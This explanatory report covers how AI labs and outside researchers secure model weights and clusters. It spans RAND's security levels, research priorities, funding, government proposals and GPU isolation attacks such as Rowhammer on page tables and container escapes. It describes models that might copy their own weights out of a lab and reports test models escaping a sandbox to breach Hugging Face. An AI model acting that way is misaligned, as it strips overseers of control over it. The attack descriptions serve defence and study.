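# How AI labs and outside researchers work together to secure AI infrastructure

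## What has to be protected in an AI cluster, and against whom?

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, train and run them on AI clusters, which are very large groups of AI chips connected by fast networks to work as one machine. A cluster can have hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. No lab secures such a cluster alone. Chip makers design the hardware, cloud companies often own the buildings, and governments have intelligence on foreign hackers that private firms lack. Labs also hire, fund or invite outside researchers to look for weaknesses and design new defences.

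Much of this effort goes into protecting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Training software runs a huge amount of data through the model, repeatedly measuring how wrong its predictions are and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The final weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model.

The main reason to guard these files above all else is that training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, collected the figures in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Inference, or running the finished model to answer requests, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, the price of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15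 trillion tokens of output. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only for inference. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might infer it from them.

A thief also escapes the lab's supervision. A lab can refuse a dangerous request or close a customer's account, but it can do neither when a stolen copy runs on someone else's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that thieves could remove the safeguards from the most capable models and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain the original developer.

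### Why the weights cannot stay offline

Companies have long protected small digital secrets, usually by keeping them offline. The root keys that underpin checks of websites' identities can be stored on a machine with no internet connection, in fragments that several people must combine. Cryptocurrency owners keep "cold wallets" offline for the same reason. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), a call for new security research, contrasts both with model weights. Nearly all the value of weights comes from online use. Customers' requests have to reach a machine that holds the weights, and the lab has to decrypt the weights before that machine can use them.

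Some keys have to be used online. Special chips can hold these keys and perform a few fixed operations with them, such as signing a message, without ever releasing them. OpenAI notes how limited those operations are. A language model needs an enormous amount of arithmetic for every answer, on files that run to terabytes, so these chips can't protect a model the way they protect a key.

The weights' size also helps protect them, because nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers and a transfer that large is hard to hide. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" for this reason. RAND adds that most people who work with a model need only its answers rather than read access to the whole file, and a lab can provide those answers through software that makes copying difficult.

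### Where the weights go

Training runs on accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs, built for AI work. They sit in host computers, fairly ordinary servers that feed them data and start and stop their jobs. A large model does not fit on a single accelerator, so its weights are split across many, which exchange results over the cluster's fast network. The software periodically saves a full copy of the weights to storage so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work.

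After training, the lab makes more copies of the model's weights. Researchers load the model to test it and train it further on narrower tasks, and staff use it internally. The lab also sends it to the clusters that serve customers, where the weights pass from storage through the host into the accelerators' memory. Sometimes a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. RAND identifies five environments where weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment and on-premises deployment.

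An intruder therefore has a choice of targets. Storage holds the complete weights file. A compromised host can expose weights on their way to the chip, unless they stay encrypted until they arrive. IAPS lists the management network, which technicians use to control and repair the machines, as a way for stolen weights to leave, alongside the main network and covert channels. It is easy to overlook because it carries no customer traffic. An attacker who takes over a staff account may not need to break into anything. OpenAI's threat model includes its own researchers' credentials, as well as cloud engineers and data centre technicians, whose access an outsider might abuse or buy.

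A data centre's physical security does much less to protect model weights if copies are kept elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers at some labs still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

### Other things an attacker might want

Some attackers want a model's capabilities and can copy some of them without accessing the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, said that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The questions arrive through the same interface that paying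 customers use, so securing storage and hosts does not stop them, and the lab has to look for suspicious patterns of use instead.

The lab's methods also need protection from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. Stolen weights give a thief one model to use immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

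Methods are also much harder to protect than weights. They sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call, so a thief doesn't have to copy terabytes of data. Employees have the easiest access. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) recounts that the US Justice Department charged a Chinese national in California with stealing AI trade secrets from his employer, Google, to start a company in China. Thiergart put the theft at over 500 documents on chip design.

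An attacker could sabotage an AI lab without stealing anything, by corrupting training data, altering the model, or making a training run go slightly wrong for months. The TrojAI report mentions an intern who allegedly damaged model training by changing code, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a Chinese news source that Reuters cited. Thiergart argues that the motive for sabotage will grow. If rival countries reach similar levels of AI capability, they will have less to steal from each other and more to gain from slowing each other down, especially once AI systems do much of the research and a few lost weeks might be impossible to make up. The claim about lost weeks depends on a forecast of how fast automated research would run, but the argument about motive holds without it, because an attacker who already has a comparable model has little use for a copy of another.

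The model itself may also be the attacker. Labs give their models access to internal systems, including the infrastructure for training and deployment, so a model that pursues the wrong goal is in the position of a disloyal employee. It might try to copy its own weights out of the lab's systems. Attacks by models were mostly hypothetical until July 2026, when OpenAI said that models under test had escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of the AI platform Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

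### RAND's two scales

The protection a cluster needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND's 2024 study sorts attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the corresponding class. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker class it should stop | Example of such an attacker | A measure RAND adds at this level |
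|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | A hobbyist hacker | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | A professional hacker working alone | Weights only on servers, not on local devices |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled employee | Staff reach the weights only through restricted software |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | An intelligence agency on a routine operation | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
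| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A leading state pursuing one of its few most important targets | Stored weights on a completely isolated network |

The top two classes are far apart. RAND envisions a capable OC4 institution running more than 100 operations a year. An OC5 operation is one of a handful and can involve roughly 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND accordingly says that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

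To build the scales, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-in. The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 on how feasible it was for each class of attacker. RAND then placed defences against a method in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on it. Eight methods were out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company used to fighting criminals may never have thought about them.

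The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND presents the levels as benchmarks to inform security teams, not as a complete standard, and the upper levels are best read as informed judgement. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 and said that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

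These levels have two limits. First, they measure protection against the theft of weights. RAND left sabotage out of scope, so a lab could score well and still be open to a corrupted training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had to build a second scale on top of RAND's to cover algorithmic insights, and they suggest that a lab might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. Second, RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and its examples of attackers are all human. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, argues that the newest models may now rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. It says the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If that is roughly right, a modest criminal group with a strong model can attempt attacks that RAND's experts expected only from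 a higher class of attacker.

### What is publicly known

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one case, "and arguably two", in which a leading model leaked permanently, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both can be right if a leak by someone with legitimate access does not count as theft, though the result for the owner is much the same.

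The best-known incidents since then involved unauthorised use of a model and leaked source code, rather than stolen weight files. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to run Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a limited circle. Nothing in the public account indicates that the group copied the model. The month before, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats these lapses as signs of a low security baseline. That seems fair for the company's everyday security, but the lapses are weaker evidence about the systems that hold the weights.

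The clean public record is not very reassuring, because a skilled theft could have happened without leaving any trace in it. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone finds them. Companies can also keep quiet about breaches. IAPS writes that when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, the company did not notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, pointed out in July 2026 that no law in force required labs to disclose publicly when their models break containment.

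No lab publishes a verified security level, so the available figures are outsiders' estimates. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force working towards SL5, gave a personal estimate that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were well below the rest. The copies on laptops are consistent with the lower end of her estimate, since RAND rules them out from SL2 upwards. About a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies broadly at SL3, with some of Anthropic's controls closer to SL4. One of these controls lets only approved programs run. Another limits how fast data can leave, but enforces the limit in the network, while RAND's SL4 requires hardware enforcement. No lab claims to have reached SL5, and *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's web page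 for Thiergart's group, says current best practice falls short of it.

The two estimates suggest some progress in a year, but they come from different people with different views of the labs, and neither rests on a published audit. Labs have a decent reason to share so little with outsiders. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some passages, partly because the company does not want to reveal its current defenses to attackers. The full text goes to its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

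## What have labs asked outside researchers to work on, and who pays?

In 2024, OpenAI published a call for research, partly to recruit help. It proposed six security measures for advanced AI infrastructure and said that putting them in place at the necessary scale would take research, investment and commitment.

1. Trusted computing for accelerators. Each chip would prove its identity cryptographically, and weights would stay encrypted until they reached a chip belonging to an authorised owner.
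2. Isolation of networks and tenants, the customers or workloads that share a cluster. The most sensitive work would run cut off from the internet, and neither another tenant nor the cloud company's own staff could get at the weights.
3. Physical and operational security for data centres. This covers familiar rules, such as requiring two people for sensitive tasks, and newer ideas such as a remote "kill switch" that isolates a site or wipes its data.
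4. Audits designed for AI. A lab that uses another company's infrastructure wants proof that its weights are safe there, and OpenAI expected general security standards to need AI-specific additions.
5. AI for cyber defence. Models would read security logs too large for human analysts.
6. Resilience, redundancy and research. Defences would overlap so that one failure does not expose the weights, and researchers would look for ways around all of them.

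Some of this already existed in 2024. Two-person rules are old, and OpenAI was using its own models to read security logs. Trusted computing was much less mature. It depends on confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a chip is processing it, and the first versions for GPUs were only just reaching the market. OpenAI called the technology "nascent" and success "far from given", and it expected flaws because the versions for ordinary processors had had several.

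OpenAI was also wary of the term "airgap", which usually means a network with no outside connection, because someone needs access to the machines to manage them. It preferred to leave the design open and ask for a network that gave attackers little to attack and no way to take data out. The post ended by inviting researchers to apply for an OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant.

### A wider list of priorities

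In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked what the whole field should work on. Most of the group came from RAND and Irregular, a company that tests AI security. They interviewed five of the 30 people they invited and listed 60 possible projects, then held a workshop with 14 experts, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants added ideas, the researchers merged duplicates, and each participant scored the projects for importance from 1 to 5.

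The researchers converted those scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide, and averaged them. Seven further experts estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers searched public sources for existing work on it. The group combined the results in a formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

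The last term reflects an assumption that every effort on a problem contributes equally, so a newcomer joining nine existing efforts would supply a tenth of the progress. The table gives the scores for 12 of the projects.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage by other states | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence on threats for AI labs | 46.75 | 0.14 |
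| Frameworks for what AI agents may do in the outside world | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Public-private partnerships for large security investments | 38.50 | 0.17 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Technical security standards | 32.50 | 0.54 |
| Government background checks for sensitive staff | 24.20 | 0.48 |
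| Specifications for top-tier red teams | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Advice on responding to incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| Online hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The rankings by importance and cost-effectiveness are almost opposites. The hub, a curated collection of tools and guidance, came first for cost-effectiveness, but the experts rated it the least important item in the table. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, if two related projects on sharing information are counted separately, and last for cost-effectiveness. Dividing the published importance score by the cost-effectiveness score gives the formula's denominator, which is about 4 for the hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. A few motivated people could start the hub, while confidential computing takes enormous effort and others are already working on it.

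A funder with a small budget and a government with a large one should therefore read the results differently. The low score for confidential computing means that one more average project would add little for the effort, not that the work can be skipped. Auditing protocols are the only project in the table to score well on both measures. They had the second-highest cost-effectiveness, although the published top ten for that measure omits them and they appear only in the list for importance.

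Confidential computing and audits were also on OpenAI's 2024 list. So was isolation between tenants, but it is not one of the 18 areas that Gekker and colleagues selected. Their list devotes far more space to governments and to AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) than OpenAI's did two years earlier.

### How much the ranking can bear

A single participant's score can change the order of the top projects considerably, because after the conversion one score of 5 counts as much as ten scores of 4. Participants could skip projects, and the deterrence strategy's average of 46.89 must come from nine scores, since every converted score is a whole number. If one of those nine people had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its average would have been 36.89 and it would have ranked seventh instead of first.

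The experts agreed much more about confidential computing than about the deterrence strategy, which ranked first. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, was 0.52 for confidential computing and 1.12 for deterrence on the original five-point scale. Confidential computing's high rank is therefore more reliable than deterrence's first place. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small, that extreme scores may have affected the results, and that they relied on professional networks for recruiting. They also acknowledge that a search of public sources misses confidential work, so a problem could look neglected when labs are working on it privately.

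Some authors' financial interests are another reason for caution. Three of the paper's 12 authors work at Irregular, which sells red-teaming, assessments and audits to AI labs and governments, and two of the three are co-founders with equity. The paper's recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and the paper recommends more work on controlling agents.

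The paper discloses all of this at the start. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers with no financial stake and asked them to check whether the method could favour the authors' firms. That is a serious safeguard, though not entirely external, since five of the authors did their work at RAND. The authors did not set the scores, but they drew up the initial list of projects, chose whom to invite and decided how to convert the scores. The strong showing of audits and red-team specifications deserves the most suspicion, because those are closest to what Irregular sells, so the case for both has to rest on other evidence.

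### Why labs spend too little on their own

A lab that pays for security keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose a measure costs $50 million and would prevent $100 million of expected harm, $20 million of it to the lab. The public would gain, but the lab would lose $30 million by paying for the measure. Economists call the harm that falls on others an externality.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor does not hurt the lab's profits in peacetime. Nevo, who is also the lead author of RAND's 2024 study and a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, adds that competition makes the problem worse, because a lab that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not may fall behind. Gekker and colleagues point out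 that each added layer of protection costs much more than the last, so the gap between private and public interest is widest at the top of RAND's scale.

Labs have their own reasons to protect an asset worth billions, and competition can sometimes help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. This is one chief executive's account, and he accepts that a race to the bottom is also real. The mechanism also works only if outsiders can see the practice, and recruits and customers cannot easily compare how well labs guard their weights.

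### Grants, philanthropy and fellowships

OpenAI's grant programme is small and seems to have paid mainly for security research on subjects other than AI infrastructure. In the programme's first two years, OpenAI reviewed more than 1,000 applications and funded 28 projects, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). OpenAI said it had learned from the projects about three subjects, which were secure code generation, autonomous cyber defences, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. None of the three concerns chips, cluster networks or data centres.

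OpenAI then set five priorities for new applicants, which were not much closer to its 2024 list. They were software patching, leaks of private training data, detecting skilled intruders, connecting AI to security tools, and protecting AI agents. Better detection would help to defend a cluster, but the priorities left out trusted computing and tenant isolation. OpenAI gave no dollar total. It also didn't list the projects, so it is unclear how many of the 28, if any, concerned infrastructure. It introduced microgrants as well, which it pays in credits for using its models, and these credits suit quick software experiments better than work on hardware.

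Philanthropic funders have focused more directly on infrastructure. Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has published a personal shortlist of neglected problems, including protecting models from theft and tampering, verifying what computing power is used for, and detecting "rogue deployments" (copies of a model that run without permission). Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced work on the shortlist, equivalent to 40 to 60 working full time. Using the same method, Chaver estimates that 150 to 200 people work on securing critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks. These rough estimates come from what Chaver calls a "relatively shallow investigation" and probably miss unpublished research.

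Chaver thinks the main shortage is of people. The field needs specialists in AI hardware, people who can write standards, founders of new organisations, and experienced security engineers from labs, large cloud companies or national security. So Coefficient Giving offers money for career changes and new organisations, and also wants to fund training and meetings.

Chaver describes a process in which a policy group defines a problem, a technical group builds a solution and the industry adopts it. Outside the labs, the building step is the weakest. Policy groups such as RAND and IAPS are well established, but many of their proposals have no organisation to build them. The process has worked at least once. IAPS promoted the idea of verifying where AI chips are located, the Trump administration mentioned it in its AI plan, and Nvidia later developed it as a feature.

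Chaver leaves AI red-teaming off the shortlist because it already has relatively plentiful money and talent. *AI Security Priorities*, however, ranks red-team specifications near the top for cost-effectiveness. Both views could be right, since many people may be testing AI models while few have worked out what a realistic test against a leading state's hackers should include.

Fellowships are meant to ease the shortage of people. *Securing AI from exfiltration* is a recruiting notice for Navigators, an incubator for future leaders of AI security projects. Its ideas for applicants include mapping the steps a model could take to copy itself out of a lab at SL3 or SL4, and designing network protocols that stop weights from leaving the servers that answer customers' requests. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists as a mentor the person who leads the SL5 Task Force's data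 centre work. The task force builds mock data centres in coordination with labs, so a fellow there might learn what a lab could use. Chaver considers ease of adoption a big factor in whether outside research succeeds.

### What governments could add

Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab could reach security level 3 (SL3) in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with its own investment. They expect SL5, the highest level, to take five years or more and, like RAND in 2024, think it needs government help.

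The US Department of Energy's laboratories already guard nuclear materials and secret data, and they could host secure computing sites or advise on them. Intelligence agencies could warn AI labs about planned operations against them. Government hackers could test a lab's defences with methods that commercial testers do not have. The government could also share the cost of security through direct funding, tax breaks or a promise to buy from labs that reach a verified security level.

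One of these proposals is to vet staff. A commercial background check covers criminal records and past employment. A government clearance also looks into finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, patterns of mental health treatment, and social media, and sometimes includes a polygraph test. The aim is to find people whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail.

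Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean operatives who obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. They note that the former Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets has since been convicted. A lab's staff also need a clearance to read classified warnings about attacks on their own company.

Full clearances for everyone would be excessive. Labs could instead use only parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, for people who can access the weights. This might require changes to employment law, and Nevo cites nuclear power as a precedent. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could slow research, deter talented people and leave labs too dependent on a few cleared staff. The workshop's scores for background checks were among the more divided, with a standard deviation of 1.13.

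Nevo's essay proposes a national programme of such measures. The White House would coordinate an "AI security sprint" across defence, intelligence, energy and science agencies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove its properties mathematically. The Department of Commerce would map the supply chains for AI hardware and software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would help design vetting for AI staff.

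Nevo proposes that the buildings be developed in stages. Officials would start with a feasibility study, then build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. In an emergency, those sites could also house a model that turned out after training to be critical to national security. Full-scale facilities would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them through partnerships, as it does with its national laboratories.

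The argument for starting early is that security of this kind takes years to develop, while a model could become strategically important much faster. Nevo calls the goal "optionality". The country would develop the tools now and decide later whether labs should have to use them, so the programme need not slow anyone down in the meantime. This is persuasive for research and pilot sites, which cost less, but weaker for the full facilities, where most of the money would be committed before anyone knew whether they were needed.

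### Objections to a national effort

A government that owns a data centre and controls who may enter has leverage over the lab whose model runs there. Gekker and colleagues suggest independent audits, perhaps through a joint board of government and industry, to stop either side from dominating. Such a board would protect the government and the lab from each other, but it would not necessarily protect the public from them. Chaver lists concentration of power among the reasonable arguments against security work in general, along with the risk of a pre-emptive strike. A rival that can no longer steal a model might attack the data centre instead.

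Subsidies are hard to justify for companies this rich. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the proceeds of Anthropic's November 2026 stock market debut at $81 billion, at least comparable to Nevo's "tens of billions" for secure data centres. The externality argument explains why a lab would choose not to pay, but does not show that it is unable to. Governments could instead require the same minimum security from every lab, an option that Gekker and colleagues also list. The companies would then bear the cost, and none would be at a disadvantage from being the only one to spend. Public money is easier to defend for things a lab cannot buy, such as intelligence, and for research that every lab can use.

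Secrecy would exclude many of the outside researchers labs say they want. Gekker and colleagues expect the detailed version of a deterrence strategy to be largely classified, and the results of government tests might be too. Researchers without clearances then could not check or build on the findings. Nevo notes that the US government has previously withheld some of its anti-tampering technology because it was sensitive, and wants agencies to license or release more of it. Unclassified summaries of how foreign states target labs would also help, though they would leave out details that defenders might need.

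### The price in time

Security also slows development. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes lab security teams as trying to improve protection without causing delays, which rules out some of the stronger measures. Estimates of how long SL5 would take differ. Nevo's sprint was meant to run for two or three years, and the SL5 Task Force is working towards 2028. *AI Security Priorities* gives a minimum of five years, which would mean 2031 at the earliest. That estimate is longer partly because it is for a lab that has actually reached SL5, whereas Nevo wants the tools to exist.

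On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

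Anthropic also committed staff and engineering work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The delay could grow longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Anthropic was also replacing third-party software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal. OpenAI said the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

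Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but one morning's trading is thin evidence about the cost of a delay. It is also unclear how much of the six weeks went to security, because Anthropic did not separate it from alignment.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would invite a whistleblower. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees'. They would be better able than readers to find out whether Anthropic used its chips any differently during the weeks of the delay.

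## How can workloads that share a cluster be kept apart?

Accelerators are expensive, so cloud companies keep them busy by letting several customers use the same cluster. Two rival firms may rent neighbouring machines, run programs on the same machine, or even use parts of a single chip. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to protect the data centre from its customers' code.

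The largest labs avoid much of this by renting whole clusters, while smaller AI companies often share them. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the largest labs rent physical machines rather than virtual ones and generally give the provider only read access to their systems. A lab with its own cluster still has to separate its jobs, since a model under test should not be able to reach the weights of an unreleased one.

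Nanos and his co-authors work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Between April and July 2026 they tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, using only publicly known flaws and configuration mistakes, some more than three years old. They were able to read other tenants' data on some clusters. On one of these clusters, they could also run code in a second tenant's environment, which they had set up for the test. The customers whose information was exposed included banks, universities, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. SemiAnalysis sells research on this market and chose its most striking cases, so the article is better evidence of which failures are possible than of how common they are.

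### Containers and virtual machines

A container packages a program with the files it needs. All the containers on a machine share one operating system, which should let each container see only its own files and processes. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, and underneath it, software called a hypervisor divides the hardware among the virtual machines. An attacker who breaks out of a container usually controls the whole host, while one who takes over a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

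AI jobs weaken a container's isolation because they need direct access to the GPU. Privileged software on the host has to connect the container to the GPU, and a bug in that software can give a tenant the host's privileges. The security company Wiz found such a bug, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many cloud services use. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a malicious customer could have taken full control of the host, then stolen or altered the data and models of every other customer on it.

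Wiz demonstrated the attack at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. Wiz says it reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025, but the contest's organiser, Zero Day Initiative, gives the date as 5 June in *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025). NVIDIA announced the fix on 15 July, either 59 or 40 days after the report.

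Getting cloud companies to install the fix took much longer. A year later, Nanos and colleagues used the same flaw to break out of containers at multiple providers. The containers ran inside virtual machines, so the researchers gained control of a virtual machine but not of the physical host, and they did not try to go further. Wiz had recommended putting at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation, around every container.

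Old software also caused the worst case in the SemiAnalysis tests. One provider let its tenants share the control software for Kubernetes, a system that assigns containers to machines, although the product's documentation advised against it. Some of the software was more than two years out of date. Another tenant sold access to AI models, and everyone else on the cluster could read its customers' prompts. An attacker might also have altered the models' answers, which is dangerous when the customer is a coding agent that runs whatever commands it receives. The provider fixed the problem after several reminders over a few months, mainly by upgrading the software.

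Large providers also fall behind on updates. Microsoft's Azure, which SemiAnalysis rates highly, passed the checks on two components but ran an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum. Updating a driver takes the machine out of service, and a big training job may be using thousands of machines at once, so operators have a reason to wait.

### Memory on the accelerator

A GPU keeps programs apart with page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. Each program should be able to reach only the locations in its own table. The operator should also wipe the memory between jobs. Guo and Tomlinson warn that otherwise the next tenant may be able to read what the last one left behind.

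Page tables are stored in memory, and an attack called Rowhammer can change them. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and reading one row of cells very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighboring rows and flip bits. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto used Rowhammer to alter page tables on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 so that an ordinary user's program could read and write all of the GPU's memory. They extracted other programs' cryptographic keys and language model weights.

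They then took over the host computer. A GPU can copy data to and from the host's main memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access. A hardware unit, the IOMMU, limits which parts of memory the GPU can reach this way. The attack succeeded with the IOMMU on because the GPU driver has to keep some of its own data in memory the GPU can reach, and the driver used that data without checking it.

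The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and then to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid them $600. NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice about Rowhammer, which recommended turning on error correction. Error correction stores extra bits with the data so that the GPU can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. It slows the GPU by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that left it off by default.

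The Toronto group soon defeated error correction. Its second paper, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack that produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with error correction off, compared with 758 for the best earlier attack. With so many flips, a few fall close enough together to defeat the correction. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error left the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The attack also gave an ordinary user full control of the host, at least on machines with the IOMMU disabled.

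The group reported the attack to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked it to keep the finding confidential until 25 August. On 21 August, 114 days after the report, NVIDIA published a notice offering guidance, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, told its members that the attack had no CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalogue that many companies use to track what they need to patch. The weakness is in the memory chips, so the lasting fixes are stronger error correction or memory that counts how often a program reads each row. Both mostly require new hardware, and their cost on GPUs is largely unknown.

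These results apply directly to workstation cards, which some clouds rent out, and much less clearly to frontier clusters. Large AI accelerators generally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and GPUThor caused no bit flips on the HBM chips the group tested. It also failed on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. That is reassuring for now, but the group's two papers came less than a year apart, and the attack in the second broke the defence that had stopped the attack in the first.

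An attacker can also learn about a neighbour without reading its memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one GPU into partitions with separate hardware for different tenants. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) examined this feature on the GH200, which links a processor and a GPU so each can use the other's memory. It found that the partitions share the counters used to decide when to move data between the two memories. By timing these moves, a spy in one partition could identify its neighbour's language model with about 90% accuracy and estimate prompt length to within five tokens on average.

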